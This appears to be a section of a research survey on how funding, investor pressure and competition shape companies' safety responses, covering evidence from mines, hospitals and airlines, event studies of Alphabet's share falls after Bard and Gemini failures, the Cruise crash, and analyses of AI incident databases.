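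- In 2004, a tax holiday let US companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 per cent instead of 35 per cent.
- In 2007 and 2008, the credit crisis hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due.
- Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much cash oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

Injuries fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that ran short. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that extra cash flow equal to about 15 per cent of a company's assets would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 per cent.

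The evidence from each event has weaknesses. The oil comparison includes only 19 oil companies. Injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the credit crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces only within the same industry, the tax-holiday estimate lost statistical significance in one of their two models. Their case depends on finding effects in the same direction across three unrelated events. They also discuss an earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt. That study had a small sample and measured safety by the violations inspectors recorded, not by injuries.

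Safety spending appears to pay for itself in these data. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate that each injury costs a company's owners about $99,000. A company short of cash may cut safety spending anyway, because the savings from preventing injuries arrive slowly and are hard to measure.

Product recalls show the same pattern. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product and had more frequent and more severe recalls. Companies with more debt due at the start of the financial crisis also had more recalls. But a recall is a response to a failure as well as a sign of one, and a company that hides a defect does not issue a recall for it. Recall counts therefore cannot show whether indebted companies were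 slower to act on the faults they knew about.

Hospitals provide the most detailed evidence of how a shortage of cash leads to harm. From 2012, the US Federal Reserve tested whether large banks could survive an economic crisis, and the tested banks became more cautious about lending to risky borrowers. *Merchants of death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2022) used data from 2010 to 2016 to compare hospitals that had borrowed from those banks with hospitals that had not. The affected hospitals got smaller and more expensive loans. They responded by increasing their revenue from patients, which grew by 5.7 per cent relative to the other hospitals.

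They did this partly by admitting more people with mild conditions, without a matching increase in doctors. Staff then failed to give proper treatment on time more often, with such failures rising by 14 to 22 per cent on five of six measures. Aghamolla and colleagues estimate that the affected hospitals together had 1,495 more readmissions and 859 more deaths from pneumonia each year. The effects were larger at hospitals that had little cash and relied heavily on bank loans, as one would expect if credit was the cause. The researchers also compared hospitals with similar characteristics, but hospitals that borrow from big banks may still differ from others in ways that changed over those years.

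### Pressure for output and quick returns

Extra income may not make a company safer if its source also makes stopping work more expensive. When the price of a metal rises, a mine has more money for safety, but it also loses more for every hour it halts production. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used short-term swings in world metal prices to see which effect was larger in US mines. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. But injuries fell when mines received more cash without a greater reward for production.

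This is the most useful comparison for AI funding because it separates the money a company has from what it would lose by slowing down. Other booms have reduced injuries, though. Li and Liang (2022), in *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?*, studied US manufacturers that gained sales when foreign countries opened their markets. An extra $1,000 of exports per worker lowered the injury rate by 0.7 per cent. The results may differ because price spikes in mining are brief and reward immediate output, while a lasting new market gives a manufacturer time and reason to buy better equipment.

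Financial targets may create pressure even at companies that have enough cash. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study in which a researcher named Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10 per cent deviation from the target was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. A shortage of cash alone would not explain this pattern, because it should have made the airlines furthest below target the most dangerous. The result fits better with managers cutting back on safety when a small saving would let them meet the target, although it does not show what those managers actually cut.

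Lenders can apply similar pressure. Loan contracts usually contain conditions, called covenants, and when a company breaks one, the lender gains more say over how the company spends money. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that the cost-cutting that follows makes workplaces more dangerous. Companies that break covenants are often in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lender's demands from the effect of the cash shortage.

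The best-known evidence on how owners affect safety comes from nursing homes. Private equity firms buy whole companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within a few years. Their share of US skilled nursing facilities rose from less than 1 per cent in 2005 to 9 per cent in 2015, according to NBER's *How Patients Fare When Private Equity Funds Acquire Nursing Homes* (2021). Gupta, Howell and colleagues found in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (2024) that private equity ownership raised patients' mortality by 11 per cent. Staffing and compliance with care standards also declined.

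According to Tradeoffs' *Private Equity's Impact on Nursing Home Quality* (2021), the researchers could compare nursing homes owned by private equity with other for-profit homes, using national data from 2000 to 2017. The result therefore concerns private equity ownership rather than the profit motive in general. The main uncertainty comes from differences between patients. Private equity homes took in healthier people, which would make their death rates look better than they should, and the 11 per cent figure depends on a statistical correction for which patients went to which homes.

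The effects of private equity have varied. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found in 2017 that injury rates fell significantly at companies bought by private equity firms, and suggested that leaving the stock market had relieved managers of short-term pressure.

Venture capital is closer to how AI developers raise money, but the evidence on it is thinner. In *Effect of venture capital investment horizon on new product development*, Shin, Bae and Ozmel (2024) argue that investors who need to sell soon push young medical-device companies to launch quickly, at the risk of more recalls. They expect the problem to be smaller when an established company is among the investors, as Microsoft, Amazon and Google are at the leading AI developers. In *Venture Fraud*, Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that among newly public companies facing shareholder lawsuits, those with venture backing were more likely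 to have committed fraud, particularly after 2010, when investors began offering founders easier terms. Among start-ups that had not yet gone public, fraud was more likely where founders had strong control. Fraud differs from selling an unsafe product, but both can involve a company hiding bad news. This result suggests that the danger may sometimes come from investors who have too little power over founders, rather than from investors who demand too much.

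### Stock-market listing and outside scrutiny

Two studies of stock-market listing reach opposite conclusions. *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?* (2022) finds fewer injuries at listed US companies than at similar private ones, a difference of about 8 per cent before any adjustment. Newspapers wrote more about safety at listed companies, and regulators inspected them more often outside the normal schedule and imposed larger penalties. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones, which supports the idea that press attention had been keeping injuries down.

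Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that safety in US coal mines "deteriorates dramatically" under publicly listed owners, mainly in the mines where productivity rose most. They attribute this partly to shareholders knowing less than managers about what happens in a mine, and partly to private owners' ties with the local community. Federal inspectors visit coal mines regularly whoever owns them, so a stock market listing may add less scrutiny there than at an ordinary factory. If so, the pressure to produce would remain without the extra scrutiny to offset it.

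Other evidence suggests that outside oversight improves safety. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024) reports that when company boards became more independent of management, the likelihood of a workplace safety violation fell by 17 per cent relative to the average.

### Competition for customers

Competition can make a company less safe when its customers want something that harms other people. A driver whose car fails an emissions test has to pay for repairs, while the pollution from a car that wrongly passes affects everyone nearby. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 private facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

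Facilities lost customers whose cars failed, so their owners had a financial reason to be lenient, even if facilities with many competitors serve areas where people own cleaner cars. The effect may also be unusually strong in this business because, where rules restrict price competition, facilities have to attract drivers with something other than a lower fee.

Airlines faced much more competition after the US government stopped controlling their fares and routes in 1978. Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. Deregulation affected every airline at once, so there is no comparison group, but the result is still a reason not to assume that competition always erodes safety. Passengers risk their own lives on a dangerous airline, so they have reason to avoid it, as do insurers and employees.

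Even so, airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their competitors. Savage, in a chapter on competition in aviation, argues that market failures leave mainstream airlines offering much the same level of safety, although in theory some should offer more safety and charge more for it. One such failure, according to Rose, is that an airline may know more about its own safety than passengers or insurers do. AI developers have the same advantage over their users.

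### Which results carry over to AI

All of these industries have safety regulators, and most have to report serious accidents. Many of the people they harm are customers or employees, who can leave or demand higher pay. AI developers face weaker checks of this kind, and their products often harm people who never used them. (Driverless-taxi companies such as Cruise, which had to report crashes to regulators, were closer to airlines in this respect.)

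The findings about cash apply best to small developers, and to failures that the developer already has a reason to repair. A developer close to bankruptcy also has little incentive to take care, because it could not pay the full damages for any serious harm it caused. Rose's data cannot separate the effect of this weak incentive from the effect of a lack of money.

Profits made no clear difference to safety at the largest airlines. Rose suggested that big airlines could raise money more easily, or that federal inspectors watched them more closely. If easier access to money is the reason, another few billion dollars should make little difference to safety at a company such as Anthropic. If inspection is the reason, a large AI developer under lighter inspection might still cut safety work when money became tight.

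The mining result applies to AI developers better than the hospital result does. A developer can change a model on its own servers without recalling anything from customers, so a repair mainly takes up engineers' time, computing power and time when the model could be in use, all of which are worth more in a boom. Injuries rose with metal prices even though mines had inspectors and the victims were their own workers, and AI developers face weaker restraints. The size of the effect could be very different in AI, however, and the export study shows that growth sometimes improves safety.

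The emissions result also still applies to failures that some users like, such as faked intimate images. The facilities broke the law by being lenient, but an AI developer may be able to please such users without breaking any clear rule. For failures that hurt the paying customer, the airline record gives no reason to expect competition to make things worse.

The evidence that scrutiny helps is harder to apply to AI developers, because scrutiny depends on journalists and regulators being able to see the harm. A stock market listing would do little to improve how a developer responds to failures that appear only in its internal logs. The nursing-home figure does not apply at all, because private equity firms buy established businesses and often cut their costs, while most investors in AI developers are paying for growth.

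Medical devices that use AI allow a more direct check, because they have a safety regulator and public recall records. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices cleared for sale in the United States, 60 of which had been recalled at least once. Listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls, which is about ten times as many recalls per device as other makers had. The odds of a recall were still 5.9 times as high for a listed company's device after adjusting for clinical testing, medical specialty and year of clearance.

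Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pushed listed companies to launch too soon. But they did not adjust for how many units of each device were in use, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used device. More troubling, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, 20 of them after more than three years. The records also miss many repairs because they leave out software updates that the maker did not label as recalls. A chatbot developer would normally fix a fault with that kind of update.

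## How share prices and owners reacted to AI failures

Shareholders who push a company to launch early may also punish it by selling their shares when the launch goes wrong. They can sell within minutes, long before a court or regulator acts. A lower share price reduces the value of the managers' own shares and makes it more expensive to raise money by issuing new ones, although it takes no cash from the company. To measure this pressure, researchers have to separate the failure's effect on the share price from everything else that moved it that day.

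### How an event study works

An event study compares what a share did after a piece of news with what it would probably have done without the news. EventStudyTools' *Introduction to event studies* sets out the usual procedure. The researcher takes a period before the news, called the estimation window, and fits a straight line to the daily returns:

R = α + βM + ε

Here R is the share's return on one day and M is the return on a market index that day. The slope β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, so a share with a β of 1.2 tends to fall by 1.2 per cent when the market falls by 1 per cent. The constant α is the share's average return on days when the market does not move, and ε is the difference between the share's actual return and α + βM.

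The researcher then uses the line to predict the share's return on each day of the event window, the short period around the news. The abnormal return (AR) is the actual return minus the prediction:

AR = R − (α + βM)

The cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is the sum of the abnormal returns for every day in the window. Multiplying the CAR by the company's market value before the news gives the abnormal gain or loss in dollars.

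Share prices also move for no obvious reason, so the researcher has to check whether the CAR is unusually large. If ε has a standard deviation of σ on an ordinary day, its total over n ordinary days has a standard deviation of σ√n. A CAR more than about twice that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

The method assumes that investors react quickly and that no other important news arrives during the period measured. It measures only what shareholders lost, so it leaves out harm to anyone else.

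### Bard's mistake, February 2023

On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, its competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT. In an advertisement for the launch, the chatbot credited the wrong telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February. That day, shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell 7.7 per cent and the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.11 per cent, as Valetkevitch (2023) reported. The index fell another 0.9 per cent on 9 February, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. stock buyers' fatigue kicks in as bond yields jump* (2023). Alphabet closed about 4.4 per cent lower that day.

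A rough value of β is enough for this example. Mascardo and Miller (2023), two University of Iowa students who analysed Alphabet for a student-run fund that April, give 1.15. A proper study would estimate both α and β, using only returns from before the announcement. This example sets α to zero because it makes very little difference over two days.

| Date | S&P 500 | Predicted return for Alphabet | Actual return | Abnormal return |
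|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February | −1.11% | −1.28% | −7.7% | −6.4% |
| 9 February | −0.9% | −1.04% | −4.4% | −3.4% |
| Two-day total (CAR) | | | | −9.8% |

News reports put the first day's loss at $100 billion, which implies that Alphabet was worth about $1.3 trillion beforehand. The abnormal return of −6.4 per cent was therefore a loss of about $83 billion on the first day, and the two-day cumulative abnormal return was a loss of about $127 billion. If Alphabet's unexplained daily moves had a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the standard deviation over two days would be 2 × √2, or about 2.8 per cent. The two-day abnormal fall was 3.5 times as large, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

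The choice of index matters more than the choice of β. Communication services companies, which include Alphabet, fell 4.1 per cent on 8 February. Subtracting that figure instead would make the first day's abnormal return only −3.6 per cent. But Alphabet is one of the largest companies in the group, so its own fall lowered the group's return. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one AI company can move a whole industry or market index, which then hides part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

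Investors' reasons for selling are much harder to establish. The headline *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) attributes the whole loss to the mistake. But Microsoft had shown a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT's technology the day before the fall, and Google held its own launch event on the day of the fall. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed the loss both to the error and to an event that "failed to dazzle". Dan Ives, an analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post (*Google's ChatGPT rival Bard gives wrong answer in ad, sending shares diving*), called the sell-off "ChatGPT driven" and said investors thought Google was playing catch-up.

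If investors were punishing the error, Google should have tested Bard for longer, but if they feared that Google was losing to Microsoft, it should have launched Bard sooner. No event study can separate these explanations, because both pieces of news arrived within the same two days.

Google did not have to withdraw anything, because Bard was not yet open to the public. A spokesperson said the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process" and that a programme of outside testers was starting that week, according to Boss Hunting, an Australian lifestyle site. Google had already announced those testers on 6 February, so the share price cannot have prompted the programme. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, according to *Chatbots put to the test in math and logic problems* (2023). That was six weeks after the error. Google had promised, before the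 shares fell, a wider release within weeks, so the sell-off did not visibly slow the launch.

### Gemini's images, February 2024

A year later, Google had renamed the chatbot Gemini and added an image generator. Users found that it drew historically inaccurate pictures, sometimes showing white historical figures as Black. On 22 February 2024, within days after complaints spread on social media, Google stopped Gemini from making images of people.

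According to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*, Alphabet's shares fell 5.4 per cent over the next four trading days, a loss of about $96 billion, while the S&P 500 fell 0.3 per cent. With the same β as before, the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is about −5.1 per cent. If the daily standard deviation was again 2 per cent, the four-day standard deviation would be 4 per cent, and a fall of this size would not be especially unusual.

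Most of the loss came on Monday 26 February, when the shares fell 4.5 per cent (Greek Reporter, 2024). Focusing on that day alone would exaggerate the event's significance, because picking the worst day after seeing the prices makes any event look more significant than it was. The delay also weakens the case that the images caused the fall, since investors had known about them since the previous week and an event study assumes that prices absorb public news quickly. By Monday there was newer material, including an answer in which Gemini declined to say whether Elon Musk or Adolf Hitler had had a worse effect on the world.

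Ben Reitzes of Melius Research warned that Google might come to seem "an unreliable source for AI", which would give competitors an opening, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google’s AI offerings*. This is better evidence of market discipline than Ives's comment about Bard, because Reitzes worried that customers would leave over the product's quality rather than its late arrival.

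Google paused the feature within days, before the shares fell, so the fall cannot have caused the pause, although managers may have acted partly to prevent a fall. On the following Tuesday, the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the images were "completely unacceptable" and that teams were working around the clock. Google planned to bring the feature back within a few weeks, but the repair took six months. When images of people returned at the end of August, Google at first offered them only to some paying users. The delay suggests that Google did not rush out a superficial fix to please investors, though it may have found the problem harder than expected.

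Alphabet's shares have fallen by similar amounts when Google did nothing wrong. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared share prices around the releases of two powerful Chinese models. Alphabet's shares fell 4.2 per cent around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and 6.5 per cent around that of Kimi K3 in July 2026, while the S&P 500 fell 1.5 per cent each time. Taboga does not attribute these falls to the releases, because company results affected prices on the same days, as did a war and a wider fall in chip shares in 2026. Even so, the falls show that a drop of about 5 per cent in Alphabet's shares is weak evidence that investors were punishing a failure.

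### Averages across many AI failures

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. Averaging over many events reduces the influence of any one day's unrelated news. The companies' value fell on average, with larger falls for small companies and for more recent failures. Accuracy failures cost shareholders most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness, in that order.

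This order fits the idea that investors care most about failures that drive away paying customers. If the pattern holds for AI developers, shareholders press hardest for repairs that developers already have commercial reasons to make. But the sample includes companies that used AI in their services as well as those that built it. With only 120 failures across four categories, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

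The result for small companies fits the view that size weakens the pressure to fix failures. A failed chatbot may threaten a small company's only product, while Alphabet still has its search advertising. The percentage fall in a developer's share price is therefore a poor measure of its commitment to safety, because investors may be judging only how much the product matters to the business.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, found a much larger effect. Five US banks and financial companies had an average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) of −21.04 per cent after AI incidents, and the financial industry as a whole lost 0.13 per cent over three days.

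With five companies, one disaster can produce such an average. If four of them lost 5 per cent and the fifth lost 85 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, even though the typical loss was 5. Suppose instead that the losses were spread more evenly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from a loss of about 46 per cent to a gain of about 4 per cent. (Both examples use invented figures to show how little five observations can establish.)

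The companies with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than companies without them. Durongkadej and colleagues treat this as part of the incidents' impact, but a bank already in trouble might lose a fifth of its value in a bad week even without an AI incident. The study justifies collecting more cases, but it is a poor basis for predicting what an AI failure would cost a bank, let alone a developer.

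### Cyberattacks as a check

For more than twenty years, researchers have studied how cyberattacks affect share prices, using far larger samples than studies of AI failures have. Like AI failures, cyberattacks come as a surprise and often harm people other than shareholders, and the company may know more about them than it admits.

*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over a three-day window was between −0.7 and −0.9 per cent, depending on the method. The result was statistically significant by the usual tests, at least at the 10 per cent level, but not after the researchers corrected two errors that make such results look more certain than they are.

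One error is to assume that prices are as calm on the day of an attack as in the estimation window. News makes shares more volatile, so a moderate fall on such a day is less remarkable than it seems. The other is to treat every company as an independent piece of evidence when an attack on one can move the shares of others. If n abnormal returns have an average correlation of r, the standard error has to be multiplied by

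√(1 + (n − 1)r).

Celeny and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.012. With 126 events, even a correlation that small would increase the standard error by 58 per cent.

The corrected result is compatible with cyberattacks having no average effect on shareholders, but it does not prove this. Data breaches stood out, with an average loss of about 1.3 per cent. The mean loss from a breach was $1.9 billion, but the median was $105 million, because a few enormous companies pulled up the mean.

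Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) studied 776 cyber-attacks in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* and found that companies lost an average of $309 million on the day the news broke. Losses were greater when influential news outlets covered the attack and when it was the company's first. The researchers suggest that companies reorganise after a first attack, which reassures investors. But investors may also come to expect attacks, in which case a developer that keeps having the same kind of failure would face less pressure each time.

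Ordinary misconduct moves prices even less. *Signalling ESG Misconduct* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit, 2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents at US companies. Shares fell by 0.08 to 0.12 per cent, and fell further when the incident was severe, widely reported or likely to affect profits. Managers would struggle to notice such a small fall among a share's normal daily movements.

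Alphabet's losses over Bard and Gemini were much larger than these figures would suggest. A fall of 0.8 per cent, the average after a cyberattack, would have cost Alphabet about $10 billion in February 2023, one-eighth of its abnormal loss on the first day alone. Investors were probably mainly revising their view of whether Google could compete in AI, since one wrong answer about a telescope could hardly cost the company $83 billion by itself. A less likely explanation is that they think AI mistakes are exceptionally costly.

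Most specialised AI developers had no public share price during the years these studies cover. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, and Anthropic are now listed, so researchers will be able to test more directly how investors react to failures. Until then, they can look instead at how a company's main owner reacts, because an owner that loses confidence can cut the budget.

### Cruise's crash and General Motors' exit

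General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, a San Francisco driverless-car company, in 2016 and had put billions of dollars into it by 2023. Cruise was racing Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, to expand its taxi service. In August 2023, after incidents including a collision with a fire engine, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet, and Cruise agreed.

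On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then stopped. Its software misjudged the collision and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff met regulators the next day. The DMV later said the staff had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it had learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had tried to play the full recording, but that a poor internet connection had interfered and nobody had described the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators rather than a deliberate plan to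 deceive them. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In early November it recalled 950 cars to change the software that had made the car pull over. Cruise had estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

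Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned on 19 November. On 29 November, GM announced that it would spend substantially less on Cruise in 2024, and it later put the cut at about $1 billion. Cruise dismissed nine senior managers and about a quarter of its staff in December. GM still put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, after Cruise's cars had begun to return to the roads with human drivers on board. In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxi service, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition.

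It is hard to tell from GM's share price what investors thought of these events, because other news affecting the company came out on the same days. On the day the DMV suspended the permits, GM also published its quarterly results and withdrew its profit forecast, and striking workers walked out of one of its most profitable factories. When GM announced the spending cuts in November, its shares rose by more than 9 per cent, but it had also announced a $10 billion share buyback that morning.

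Judging by the dates, regulators were probably the main source of discipline. Cruise kept its driverless taxis running for 22 days after the crash, and GM, which controlled the company, did not publicly stop them. Cruise took the cars off the road nationwide only after California suspended its driverless service there. The suspension also changed GM's calculation, because Cruise could no longer earn money from driverless rides in its most important market but still had costs.

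The permit mattered far more than the fines, which would not have had this effect on their own. Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency, $500,000 under its agreement with prosecutors and $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The total, about $2.1 million, is roughly 0.02 per cent of what GM spent on the company.

GM paid for the outside investigation, the recall and a cautious return to the road. An owner with less money might have closed Cruise in 2023, before the company could show that it had repaired the software. GM's final withdrawal is harder to count as discipline for the crash, because it came 14 months later, when Waymo was well ahead. GM might have made the same decision without a crash, although Cruise's loss of a year of driverless service had helped Waymo gain that lead.

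California could stop Cruise by suspending a permit the company needed for driverless trips. Google needed no such permit to offer Bard or Gemini, so its managers could decide when each product was ready.

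## What incident records show about company responses

Cruise's crash left a detailed record because regulators, prosecutors and a law firm all investigated it. Most AI failures get no such investigation, and the main public record of them is a set of databases compiled from news reports. These databases list thousands of incidents, meaning reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. They contain mostly what journalists noticed and chose to write about, which limits their use for checking whether rich developers respond differently from poor ones.

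### How the databases are built

Most of the evidence comes from three databases. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and its editors check them and group them by incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that takes clusters of related articles from a news service and uses language models to pick out those about AI harms. Volunteers also maintain the AIAAIC Repository, which covers controversies over algorithms and automation as well as AI.

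How a database is built affects how many incidents it contains. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor. The OECD's software processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a separate incident. In the AIID, 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions, so the database depends on a small group of people.

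Before a harm appears in either database, it has to pass six filters. Someone must detect it, recognise that an AI system was involved, keep a record, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses at each stage multiply. If 80 per cent of one kind of harm passed each filter, 26 per cent would reach the database. If only half of another kind passed each filter, less than 2 per cent would. (These percentages are invented.)

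According to Mengesha and colleagues, incident records will almost certainly include an American chatbot's shocking answer that spreads on social media. The records probably won't include a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country, because no single victim has the money to pursue the case and no journalist hears of it.

A count of entries is also a poor measure of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm or suicide among US users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described whole patterns of use. One drew on figures OpenAI had published about its own users. Conversely, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026),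 a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that a single product can generate many entries.

News reports are an even weaker guide to what a company did afterwards. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that incident databases mostly contain only general descriptions of incidents. New laws will not close this gap soon. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only the most serious incidents at a few leading developers, and they do not require the reports to be made public either.

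### Who answers after an incident

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had been tagging reports that contained a response, defined as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system. They had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents.

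Only five of the 163 met the editors' own definition. (One passage in the paper gives the total as 64, but 163 fits the paper's other figures, including its finding that 97 per cent of the tagged reports failed the definition.)

Some of the remaining reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing articles under the names of fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had promised that humans wrote them. The developer of a sepsis-prediction tool said customers could adjust it after researchers found that it made far more errors in a hospital than the developer had advertised.

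Other tagged reports did not come from the responsible company. After students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates, the editors tagged 21 reports as responses, and these described what parents, the school, the police and lawmakers did.

The companies' official statements gave little detail. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch in 2016. The maker of a security robot that hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre issued what it called a field incident report. Google acknowledged on X that Gemini was producing inaccurate historical images. Richards and colleagues found that the companies promised to learn from these failures without explaining what they had learned or would do differently. A vague statement does not prove that the repair was poor. Google, for example, stopped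 Gemini from generating images of people for six months.

The study also found that the same organisation had built and deployed the system in 45 per cent of all incidents, but in only 33 per cent of those with a tagged response. Large technology companies were involved in about two-thirds of the incidents in this group.

Richards and colleagues suggest that a powerful company can ignore embarrassing publicity unless a regulator or another organisation puts pressure on it. Among the incidents that drew a response, they found seven in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and deployed. In three, the authorities held the company to account, including under existing trading and data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly insubstantial, such as a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Microsoft responded to the Tay episode with a blog post, but when the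 company harmed another organisation, it opened an inquiry within a month.

These cases make the explanation plausible, but the gap between 45 and 33 per cent is weak evidence for it. With only 48 incidents, the gap amounts to about six cases, and it comes largely from tagged reports that were not company responses. Nobody knew who had built or deployed the system in 29 per cent of the incidents with responses, compared with 9.4 per cent of all incidents. Most of these cases involved deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of real people), and the responses came from victims, lawmakers and others. Without these incidents in either group, the gap almost disappears, as organisations that built and deployed the system account for about 47 per cent of the incidents with responses and 50 per cent of all incidents.

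Official statements of any kind are extremely rare in the database, whatever the size of the company, and the data don't show that large technology companies respond less often than others.

### What companies are reported to do

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used news articles instead of the editors' tags. It took 9,705 entries from the same three databases, with one article for each. A language model listed the actions that each article reported and sorted them into types. The study excluded 2,803 entries in which the model found no reported action and another nine with formatting errors, which left 6,893.

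| Type of response | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | Lawsuits, prosecutions, official investigations | 33.5–44.6% |
| Correction or restriction | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a product, pausing its use in one country | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial or market measure | Compensation, settlements, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Denial or avoidance | Rejecting responsibility, refusing to act | 3.3–4.4% |

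Each range gives the lowest and highest share among the three databases, and one entry can belong to several types. The shares exclude entries with no reported action. Including those entries would lower each share for the three databases combined by a little under 30 per cent.

We can't conclude from these records that courts and regulators act more often than companies do, because lawsuits are public and make good news stories, while a developer can retrain a model without telling anyone. The correction category also excludes new technical safeguards and changes to monitoring, which Popchanovska and colleagues counted separately. The low figure for denial is probably an underestimate, since news outlets rarely report on a company's silence or delay.

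Most importantly, nobody checked whether the reported actions took place or worked. Popchanovska and colleagues counted announced plans as well as completed ones, but companies may reverse their plans. The technology news site CNET told staff in January 2023 that it would stop using an AI tool after errors came to light in articles produced with it. By February, it was reportedly preparing to start again. CNET's parent company did pause the articles for a time, yet the model did not label either of the two entries about the episode as a correction or restriction.

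To test the model's summaries of the articles, the researchers had a second model check 375 of the actions the first had listed. The second model judged 87 per cent of them faithful to the source. In most of the errors, the first model had left out words that showed doubt or identified who was making a claim, which can make a company's account of its own conduct look like established fact.

The study also uses only one article per entry, generally the first one linked. An article published in the week of a failure cannot describe a fix that takes six months, so the study captures first reactions better than final outcomes.

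*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) separates the actions of AI companies from those of everyone else. Across 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository, AI companies made a public statement in 46 per cent, changed the design of the system in 10 per cent, paid compensation in 5 per cent and discontinued a product or feature in about 4 per cent.

Public statements were more than four times as common as reported design changes. Some of this difference must come from unreported repairs, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. They used a language model to classify the actions, and it disagreed with human reviewers in 13 per cent of the cases checked, so the smallest shares are especially uncertain. Even so, a public statement is a poor sign that a repair visible to outsiders will follow.

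### Whether filings change after an incident

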